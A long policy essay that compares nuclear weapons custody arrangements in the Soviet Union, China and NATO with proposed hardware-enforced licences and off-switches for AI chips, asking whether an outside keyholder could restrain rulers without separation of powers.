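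On September 2, 1991, the American senator Sam Nunn asked Gorbachev whether he had kept control of the nuclear weapons during the coup. Gorbachev answered "Absolutely" and added that they could not have been out of central control, according to a record of the meeting (National Security Archive, 2021). But for three days, Gorbachev had not been part of that central control. Nunn was not reassured, and went home to start a programme that helped to secure and remove Soviet weapons.

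### A political weakness

Tsypkin concludes that the technical barriers worked, since they made it practically impossible for one faction to take over the strategic weapons. The weakness was "political, not technical". The KGB could cut off the president because it ran his telephones, and the General Staff officers who should have objected had learned over decades to fear the KGB.

Gorbachev did poorly on the tests of independence that apply to any keyholder, because one organisation controlled his guards, his communications and his visitors. A longer code or a fourth terminal would not have helped him under those conditions. The officers around the terminal had orders to obey only the president, but they had no way to ask him for instructions.

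The plotters' failure was largely political too. Boris Yeltsin's elected Russian government openly resisted them. The speaker of the Soviet parliament had joined their discussions but refused to join their committee. Yanaev's hands shook at his press conference on August 19, and Tsypkin writes that he was drunk throughout the coup. It was safer for an officer to wait than to activate a terminal for him, because the officer might have had to explain this to Gorbachev or Yeltsin a week later.

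If the plotters had clearly won, the same officers might well have given Yanaev his terminal. They could refuse because nobody knew who would be in charge next, and because the three service commanders had the weapons and the troops. Compute keyholders might also be able to refuse during a disputed succession. The law could help by specifying who must confirm a new leader before anyone hands over a key, since in 1991 the officers had to decide for themselves.

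Gorbachev's successors drew a narrower lesson from August 1991. Yeltsin broke up the KGB. Vladimir Putin later reunited some of its parts, but kept the leaders' bodyguards, communications and wartime bunkers in services that answer directly to the president. As of 2004, Tsypkin knew of no change to the nuclear command system itself. The reorganization was a sensible response and made the president harder to isolate, but it gave nobody any more power to refuse him.

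### China's warheads

China keeps warheads and missiles apart, as well as dividing the work of firing them. In *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) estimate that the country has about 620 nuclear warheads and believe that it stores nearly all of them away from their launchers. The main store is in the Qinling mountains, and one base of the Rocket Force (the missile service) only oversees the central stockpile. Before a land-based missile can carry a warhead, that base has to release the warhead, a specialist unit has to deliver it, and crews have to fit it.

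Analysts describe six stages of alert for China's nuclear force. At the fourth, selected base commanders receive authority to launch, but they can use it only on a formal order from the Central Military Commission. In a report to other governments in April 2026, China described the command of its nuclear force as "highly centralized".

Each group in this chain can prevent a launch by doing nothing, just as an approver could stop chips that need renewed approval to keep running. But all the groups take orders from the same commission. A depot commander who refused to release his warheads would be defying the only body he answers to, and it could replace him.

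In *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications Systems of the People's Republic of China*, Cunningham (2019) traces China's nuclear command arrangements to rules from 1967 that put the missile force directly under the Central Military Commission, while the other services took their orders through regional commands. She writes that the top political leaders in the Politburo Standing Committee must also authorise any use of nuclear weapons. A computer network now lets commanders skip levels and send an order straight to a launch company, so fewer officers can delay it.

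The Soviet system had developed similarly. The nuclear analyst Bruce Blair told the Los Angeles Times in 1991 that Soviet leaders could bypass the whole chain of command and fire some missiles by remote control. In both countries, technology that gave leaders more control over their officers also removed people who might have refused orders. AI that replaces soldiers and officials would have the same effect on a much larger scale.

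China's leaders have accepted a military disadvantage in exchange for this control. In the 1990s, Chinese weapons scientists asked the United States for help with electronic locks for warheads. The United States gave none, so China probably built its own or got help from Russia. Cunningham points out that locks should have made it unnecessary to store warheads separately, and that separate storage makes the force harder to protect from a surprise attack. China kept the warheads apart anyway. Cunningham also finds no evidence that the leaders have authorised anyone to launch if an attack kills them.

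China's leaders had some reason to worry about subordinates. Marshal Lin Biao, Mao's chosen successor, ordered the nuclear force's only known alert in October 1969, during a border conflict with the Soviet Union. Historians disagree about whether his order mentioned the missiles, which could not have reached a Soviet city. Two years later Lin died in a plane crash while fleeing China, after what the party described as a plot to kill Mao.

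Xi Jinping seems to have little trust in his generals. In July 2023 the Rocket Force lost its commander and its political commissar in a corruption investigation, and their replacements came from the navy and the air force. Kristensen and colleagues think that these purges make it unlikely that the leadership would hand warheads to the military in normal times.

The commission at the top has meanwhile shrunk as Xi has concentrated power. According to AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* (2026), the removal of two generals in August left two of seven members active, one of them Xi. ABC News' *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026) reports that the other, a general, joined the Politburo in October. China can still truthfully say that the commission controls the weapons, but Xi now has only one colleague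 on it, and the others have been removed.

### When speed starts to matter

Strict control is easier for a force that expects to have time to prepare for war. China has promised never to use nuclear weapons first, and its leaders have assumed that tension would rise for weeks before a war, giving crews time to fit the warheads. That assumption may be weakening. The Pentagon believes China wants to be able to launch as soon as it detects incoming missiles. It also says China has probably loaded more than 100 missiles into new silos, and it expects many of China's warheads to be at higher readiness by 2030.

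Kristensen and colleagues are less sure. They saw no widespread loading at the silos in commercial satellite images, and they think the new exercises and equipment could also serve the older policy of waiting out an attack. It is unknown whether the missiles in the silos carry warheads.

A smaller sign of the same pressure came in 2025, when a director at the Rocket Force's equipment academy won official praise for removing security measures that slowed command, according to the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute. But the foundation also notes a 2021 article in the Chinese military's newspaper that argued against automating retaliation, citing false alarms from 1980 and 1983.

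Submarines are an even harder case. A submarine can't deter an attack if its warheads are stored in a mountain, and if headquarters loses radio contact with the crew, it can't send an officer with a written order instead. Cunningham expects that this may lead China's leaders to consider giving crews launch authority in advance. American officials have told Kristensen and colleagues that some Chinese submarines already carry warheads on patrol, but nobody has confirmed it.

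So even a ruler who badly wants negative control may loosen it when delay becomes dangerous. With AI, there would be pressure to hurry from the start. A company that waits two weeks for three signatures loses ground to its competitors, and if a government believes it is in a race with another country, its own laboratories will complain that the wait is putting them behind.

### How far the comparison goes

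Nuclear controls are good evidence that a ruler with no courts to fear may still divide a dangerous power. The division can be real, with different people, equipment and places. A ruler worried about his security chief could do the same with compute, for example by letting the interior ministry hold the weights of a surveillance model and having the army guard the chips, so that neither could run the model alone. This would also protect the public from a coup by either of them, and perhaps from a police chief acting on his own.

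But it would not protect anyone from the ruler, because no depot commander or missile crew has the job of judging whether the ruler's order is right. Democracies can lack this check too, since an American president can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's consent. The physicist Wolfgang Panofsky told the Los Angeles Times during the coup that if the top leadership becomes desperate, "there are no safeguards in any country".

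A system built to stop subordinates from acting alone may also make the leader harder to remove, because it takes the decisive weapon away from every possible challenger. This effect is limited for nuclear weapons, since a ruler can hardly use them on his own capital, but it could be greater for AI, which he could use there every day.

Nuclear controls are also hard to copy for compute because chips are used every day. A warhead can deter attack while it sits in storage for decades, but idle chips only waste money. China's nuclear custodians have faced one known alert in six decades, whereas a compute keyholder who reviewed 20 requests a week would make about 1,000 decisions a year. Few people can treat the thousandth request as seriously as the first, and a ruler could hide a dangerous one among hundreds of harmless ones.

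Compute also has civilian value. A country loses nothing on an ordinary day if nobody can fire its missiles, but a cluster may be running hospital software and translating court documents alongside the interior ministry's work. Keyholders who stop the whole site will hurt people they want to protect. To stop only the harmful work, they have to identify it, and a surveillance task can pass for other work in a way that a launch order cannot.

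The most serious difference is probably that model weights can be copied. If a thief takes a warhead, a count of the stockpile will eventually reveal the loss. If an engineer copies a model's weights, the original stays in place and the copy will run on any suitable machines. The keyholders can then refuse access to their own cluster while the security services run the model on another, so separating the weights from the chips helps only until the first copy gets out. The chips are also harder to guard. China can keep its 620 warheads in a few guarded places, but a single large data centre holds hundreds of thousands of chips, and a government can move some of them or split the work between sites.

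Compute is easier to control than nuclear missiles in one respect. Nobody can recall a missile after launch, so every check has to come before it. A training run lasts for weeks and a surveillance system for years, and both need electricity throughout. Keyholders who learn partway through that they approved the wrong thing can still withdraw their approval, provided they are still in office and the withdrawal actually stops the machines.

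In both the Soviet and Chinese systems, the leader had the power to replace every keyholder. Some Cold War missiles were controlled jointly by the host country and a foreign government, so the host's leader could not replace the foreign keyholder.

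## Could a key held abroad or built into hardware supply the missing check?

In October 1959 the United States agreed to place 15 Jupiter missiles in Turkey. According to Bernstein's *Cuban Missile Crisis*, Turkey would own the missiles but not their nuclear warheads, and a launch would need the consent of both governments. Britain had a similar arrangement for 60 American Thor missiles. A British officer held the key that launched the missile, and an American officer held the key that armed the warhead.

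Turkey was the harder case, because its army overthrew the government in May 1960. The Jupiters had not arrived, but American bombs and short-range rockets were already there. The National Security Archive (2019) has published a record in which congressional staff warned that coup leaders "might seize control of one or more of the inadequately protected weapons". The staff also said NATO's commander, General Lauris Norstad, had twice almost ordered the weapons out of the country. Norstad denied this and said officers had only reviewed routine evacuation plans.

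The same committee feared that Turkish soldiers might take weapons from their American guards. A Turkish ruler could not dismiss the guards, but his troops could overpower them. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, according to the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No 160* (1962). Anyone who seized a locked weapon would still need the code, which could stay in another country.

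These controls made it harder for Turkey to start a nuclear war alone, but they did not protect Turks from their own army or stop Turkey from isolating a weapons site. After a failed coup in July 2016, the Turkish authorities cut off mains electricity for almost a week at Incirlik, the air base where the United States keeps about 50 nuclear bombs.

### A licence that the chip checks

An AI chip could have a similar lock. It would run large jobs only while it had a recent approval, and one of the required signatures would come from outside the host state.

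*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, by James Petrie, Onni Aarne, Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple, sets out the broadest version. A sealed box would hold the AI chip and a second processor, which would monitor everything that enters or leaves the chip and could block computations that break a set of rules. One rule could require an unexpired licence for any computation above a certain size. The power to set the rules could belong to anyone from the chip's owner to a group of states.

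*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes a simpler device in more detail. The approver has a private key, a secret number for signing licences. The manufacturer builds the matching public key into the chip's circuit. The public key can check a signature but cannot produce one, so an engineer who takes the chip apart finds nothing that would help to forge a licence. Having the key fixed in the circuit may be the most valuable feature in a state without separation of powers, because a ruler cannot replace it by decree, as he could a minister.

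The chip generates a new random number for each licence request, and the licence works only for that number, so nobody can reuse an old approval. Each licence adds to an allowance that falls with every operation and returns to zero when the chip loses power. The chip stops when the allowance runs out, so the outside keyholder does not have to send a halt order, which the ruler could intercept.

Several people or governments can share the power to approve. A chip could check a separate signature from each, or the holders could use a threshold signature, which a set number of them produce together without assembling the whole private key. This removes a danger of Shamir's method, in which whoever creates the pieces starts with the entire secret. If three of five holders must sign and only two are in the host state, the ruler can neither grant nor withhold a licence alone.

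The last element is tamper resistance. In the sealed-box design, sensors would wipe the secrets inside if they detected an attempt to open the enclosure, and could also blow tiny fuses that ruin the chip. Petrie's off-switch would instead spread thousands of small circuits across each chip, each checking licences independently. An attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the logic around them. Petrie estimates that 10,000 such circuits would take up about 0.5% of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

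The length of a licence matters because a site can keep computing until the licence expires. Petrie suggests that licences last for days, so that a broken network connection does not stop legitimate work. Expiry would then protect much better against training than against surveillance. Suppose a site with 100,000 chips has a week's allowance left when the outside keyholder refuses to renew. If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the site can still do about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations. This is a quarter of the 10²⁶ threshold in China's draft export controls, so the ruler could not train a new frontier model from scratch. But a model that uses 100 billion weights at a time needs only about 2 × 10¹⁴ operations to read a 750-word text, so the ruler could use it to read about 120 billion such texts.

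### What exists in 2026

Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, does not offer such a lock. The company told Reuters in December 2025 that neither it nor anyone else can disable its AI chips remotely, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA's new GPU location verification feature for AI GPUs to stop smuggling*. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) lists off-switches, remote disablement and hardware-enforced licensing among the mechanisms that still need research and development. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) put the approval of individual jobs two to five years away. Such approval would require mass production of new hardware, so chips already in data centres would stay unlocked even after the design was finished.

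Companies can already report roughly where a chip is. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips must use its tracking software, Fleet Intelligence. The tool covers more than 100,000 chips, and its records are used in audits by the US Commerce Department, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*. Nvidia gave no starting date for the requirement, and such methods can locate a chip to within about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is precise enough to detect that a chip has moved from Malaysia to China, but a chip's location doesn't show what it is being used for.

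The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, has the same limit because it would not require anyone to approve a computation. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March, which would require exported chips to have a mechanism for checking whether someone has illegally diverted them. On-site audits would count as such a mechanism. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on December 3 the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to add the bill to the annual defence package, but Congress had not yet passed the bill.

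Chip companies have reasons to play down what is technically possible, so claims about feasibility need some care. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, who supports the bill, says Nvidia's own representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements. Locking a chip against a government that physically possesses it is much harder than locating it, so Foster's account provides little evidence about whether a full off-switch would work.

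US law provides one form of key held abroad. Since November 19, 2026, an overseas data centre has needed an American licence to supply more than 12 million points of processing performance to companies headquartered in China, according to *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026). That is only about 760 H100 chips if the rule uses the Commerce Department's standard measure. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that companies also need a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil.

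The US government can therefore forbid a data centre in Malaysia to serve a Chinese customer, but it enforces the rule by threatening penalties and withholding future chips, and it cannot shut down the machines already there. The rule is also meant to keep computing power from China, and does not cover a host government's use of the chips to spy on its own citizens.

### Who could hold the outside key?

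The obvious candidate to hold the key is the operator's home government, which for most frontier companies outside China is the United States. A Gulf ruler cannot appoint, dismiss or arrest American officials. American courts and newspapers could examine those officials' decisions, and American intelligence agencies may know more about the ruler's security services than any international official would.

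But a government that needs the ruler as an ally may not want to refuse him. After Saudi agents killed the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in 2018, Congress voted to block about $8 billion of arms sales, mainly to Saudi Arabia and the UAE. President Trump vetoed the resolutions in July 2019, and the Senate failed to override the vetoes. One of the chip bills in the defence package would give Congress a similar 30-day window to block export licences for advanced chips. The dispute over the arms sales suggests that separation of powers abroad would lead to public argument about a ruler's conduct, but not necessarily to a refusal.

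Dividing control among several states would make the check less dependent on one alliance. If the United States, a European country and India each held a key and two had to sign, a ruler would need to win over two governments. Those governments might still exchange favours, with one approving a client's surveillance system in return for help elsewhere. If all three had to sign, one government could refuse during a trade dispute and stop a hospital's computers. The group would also have to agree on what counts as abuse, and its members may run surveillance programmes of their own.

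An international body could employ specialists and apply one standard to every host. It could enforce its decisions without an army if the chips stopped by default without its signature. Its staff would need protection from their own governments. In September 2018 Meng Hongwei, the Chinese president of the international police organisation Interpol, flew from France to China and disappeared. China later announced that it was investigating him for bribery, and Interpol received his resignation. A signing body would have to avoid giving a decisive key to anyone whose passport, pension or family a ruler could threaten.

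| Outside keyholder | Why a host ruler would struggle to control it | Why it might still approve abuse |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's home government | It has its own police, courts and chip supply | It may need the ruler as an ally or customer |
| Group of states | The ruler would have to win over several governments | Members may trade approvals for favours |
| International body | It can spread staff and keys across countries | It depends on governments for money and staff |

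The chipmaker could hold the key with less delay than any of these. But a company able to switch off most of the world's frontier compute would pose a worse form of the danger that led people to propose a government veto.

### What a refusal would stop

An outside key would work best against a ruler who wanted to train a powerful model for the security services on imported chips. Such a run takes weeks and uses a large share of the site's computing capacity, so the keyholder would see an unusual request and have time to refuse it. If the ruler's engineers had lied about the run to get it started, it would stop when the last licence ran out.

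Soldiers could seize the chips but not the private key, and cutting the power would reset every allowance to zero, so the ruler would have to break the locks. If a laboratory needed a day to unlock each chip, a hundred laboratories would take almost three years to unlock 100,000. A design flaw would be far more serious, because the same trick might open every chip at once. Petrie mainly analyzes an attack by a secret private project with about $1 billion, and treats a national government with open physical access as a more ambitious case. A host ruler would fit that second case, with the added advantage that nobody could evict him from the site.

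The locks could also protect the model. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes encrypting a model's weights so that only approved devices can decrypt them, with the developer's safeguards in place. A stolen copy would then be useless on other machines. This is a good answer to the problem that weights are easier to steal than warheads, but it works only for a model that has never been outside such devices, which excludes models that developers have already published.

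Surveillance would be harder to stop, because the keyholder has to recognise it. A processor can count operations and check which model is running, but it cannot determine what someone will do with the answers. The same paper notes that a search for security flaws looks the same whether the user means to repair them or exploit them. A search for strike leaders could likewise look like translation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that a verifier may need substantial access to a developer's algorithms to judge individual jobs, and the developer and the host would both resist that.

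Local staff are another weak point. If the police threaten an engineer's family, the engineer can label a forbidden job as a permitted one, and the signature from abroad will still be genuine. An outside body could send inspectors or pay whistleblowers, but the host government controls the inspectors' visas and can arrest the whistleblowers.

| What the ruler does | Would an outside refusal stop it? |
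|---|---|
| Trains a frontier model on locked chips | Yes, when the licence expires |
| Runs mass surveillance on locked chips | Only if the keyholder recognises it |
| Seizes the site and its chips | It would make them useless while the locks hold |
| Forces staff to mislabel a job | No, unless someone outside finds out |
| Uses domestic, smuggled or older chips | No |
| Runs a published model on those chips | No |
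| Refuses a rival's licence or cuts off its power | No |

Unlocked chips are plentiful. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, as much compute as one or two of the leading supercomputers of early 2026. A ruler who only wants to read messages would need far fewer chips.

The last row of the table follows because the holder of an outside key can block the use of compute but cannot order it, and so cannot cancel a government's veto. If the interior minister refuses electricity to a newspaper's data centre, a keyholder in Brussels or Washington cannot restore it. An outside key would therefore remove some of the ruler's power to use compute but none of the power to deny it to others.

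### Whose interests would it serve?

The Jupiters show how a foreign keyholder may treat its host. In October 1962 Kennedy promised, without the Turkish government's knowledge, to remove them as part of the deal that ended the Cuban missile crisis. Shortly before the missiles were removed, US Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told his Turkish counterpart that Washington had refused to discuss them with the Soviets as a match for the missiles in Cuba, according to the National Security Archive. The Americans made the decision for their own reasons and lied to Turkey about it, though it may well have helped to prevent a nuclear war in which Turks would have died too.

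The June 2026 order against Anthropic showed that the US government will use such a power abruptly. With a signing key, the same officials could have stopped data centres in another country without issuing an order. They could also have threatened a halt to win a trade dispute.

Careful design would only partly reduce these serious risks. The key could cover only the largest jobs. The rules could require several states to agree, and could make each refusal public. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* lists "irrevocably allowed workloads" as one possible rule, which could keep hospitals and water systems running whatever the keyholders thought of the host. It also describes a version that verifies claims about a computation but blocks nothing. That version would give foreign governments no new means of coercion, but the ruler could carry on after being caught.

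A self-interested foreign veto could still be better than none for people in the host country. Even a foreign government that does not care about the country's dissidents has reason to refuse its ruler a model that could attack power grids abroad. It has much less reason to refuse a model for surveillance of the ruler's own citizens. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a paper on governing AI agents, says of its own licensing design that "the license signing key is the locus of governance authority". Moving the key to Washington would give that authority to people whom the host country's citizens did not elect and cannot remove.

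Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that a built-in way to disable chips would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". Its example is the Clipper Chip of 1993, which encrypted messages but let the US government keep a way to read them. Researchers found basic flaws in it. The comparison is only partly fair. Nvidia is attacking hidden controls with a single point of failure, whereas a licensing lock could have a public design, several keyholders and no access to the user's data. But sabotage is a real danger. Petrie acknowledges that an attacker who destroyed all the signing keys would permanently disable the chips, and recommends backups in several countries and different keys for different batches of chips.

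### Would a ruler accept the chips?

China's reaction to a suspected remote shutdown switch, which probably did not exist, suggests how it would treat a real one. On July 31, 2025, the Cyberspace Administration summoned Nvidia to explain possible "backdoor safety risks" in the H20, a chip for the Chinese market, according to Fortune (2025). TRT World reports that the agency said American AI experts had revealed mature technology for tracking Nvidia's chips and shutting them down remotely. The agency also mentioned American lawmakers' calls for tracking, an apparent reference to the Chip Security Act.

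Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors and gave nobody remote access or control, according to Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*. The article adds that a summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law. The agency published no evidence of a backdoor. It may have wanted to push companies towards Chinese chips, as its later guidance against Nvidia did, or its fear may have been real. American officials had given it some reason for fear. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had defended selling the H20 as a way to keep China "addicted" to American technology, according to Quartz's *China questions Nvidia over fears of security risks with its H20 chip*.

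Smaller states have less choice, and Gulf governments have already accepted American conditions on who may use their largest campus. Buyers also accept tracking if it gets them chips. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a server company with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that if promising to install Fleet Intelligence would help with approval, "by all means, we're going to do it". But an off-switch is a much larger concession than a tracker, and a ruler might buy locked chips for commercial customers and use unlocked ones for the security services. So an outside key seems most achievable in the states that most need foreign chips, though even there it would probably be least useful for the work their rulers would most want to hide.

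China might accept a key in foreign hands if the United States accepted one too. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* considers a treaty in which several major states must approve any change to the rules for everyone's chips. In its simple model, the treaty is stable if breaking it would give a state no more than a 75% chance of winning the AI race, racing carries at least a 10% risk of catastrophe, and winning is worth less than about 1.5 times as much as the present balance of power. As a rough check, breaking the treaty at those limits is worth 0.75 × 0.9 × 1.5 ≈ 1.01, compared with 1 for keeping it, so a state would be almost indifferent.

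Such a treaty could keep Xi from going ahead with a dangerous training run, which no ministry in Beijing could do. It is much less likely to protect Chinese citizens from surveillance. Each government would be guarding against the other's AI, and the easiest bargain would leave each free to use AI as it liked at home.

### Keeping the compute out

A simpler course is to keep frontier data centres out of states where nobody can refuse the ruler. Petrie concedes that direct physical control of data centres is the most straightforward way to govern compute, and presents chip locks as a remedy when commercial pressure puts chips in places with little oversight. If the machines are in Texas or Norway, a Gulf ruler cannot seize them, cut off their power or threaten their engineers. Companies and hospitals in the Gulf could still use the models over the internet, and the developer could refuse requests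 from the security services, as OpenAI refused the users it banned.

This option needs no new technology and takes effect before the host has any leverage. Henry Owen, a State Department official, made a similar argument against the Jupiter missiles, warning that once in place they would be "a standing commitment which could not easily be recalled" if an irresponsible government came to power in Turkey. In 1975, when Turkey was closing American bases in a dispute over Cyprus, US Defense Secretary James Schlesinger talked of telling the Turkish government that there had been some mistake and taking the remaining weapons out, which nobody could do quickly with a gigawatt of chips.

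The harm would fall partly on people who have done nothing wrong. The host country would lose investment, construction work and the chance to train local engineers. Its hospitals and banks would depend on machines that a foreign government could cut off, and their data would leave the country. A rule that excluded every state without separation of powers would shut out much of the world, and the governments applying it would face disputes over how to classify states such as Singapore. Rulers could also turn to Chinese suppliers, and the Chinese government would have little interest in restraining those rulers.

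A size limit would be less harsh. Companies could build enough capacity abroad to serve local customers but keep the clusters that can train frontier models at home. The host would get much of the benefit, and a ruler who seized the site could not use it to develop the next model. The ruler could still use it for surveillance, and if distributed training improves, several small sites could together do the work of a large one.

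This advice comes late for the Gulf campuses, though companies could still apply it to the phases they have not built. It does not apply to compute that a state builds for itself. China makes chips of its own, which no foreign government can lock. According to Faisal, Nvidia had by December 2026 stopped selling China even the H200 chips that Washington allowed.
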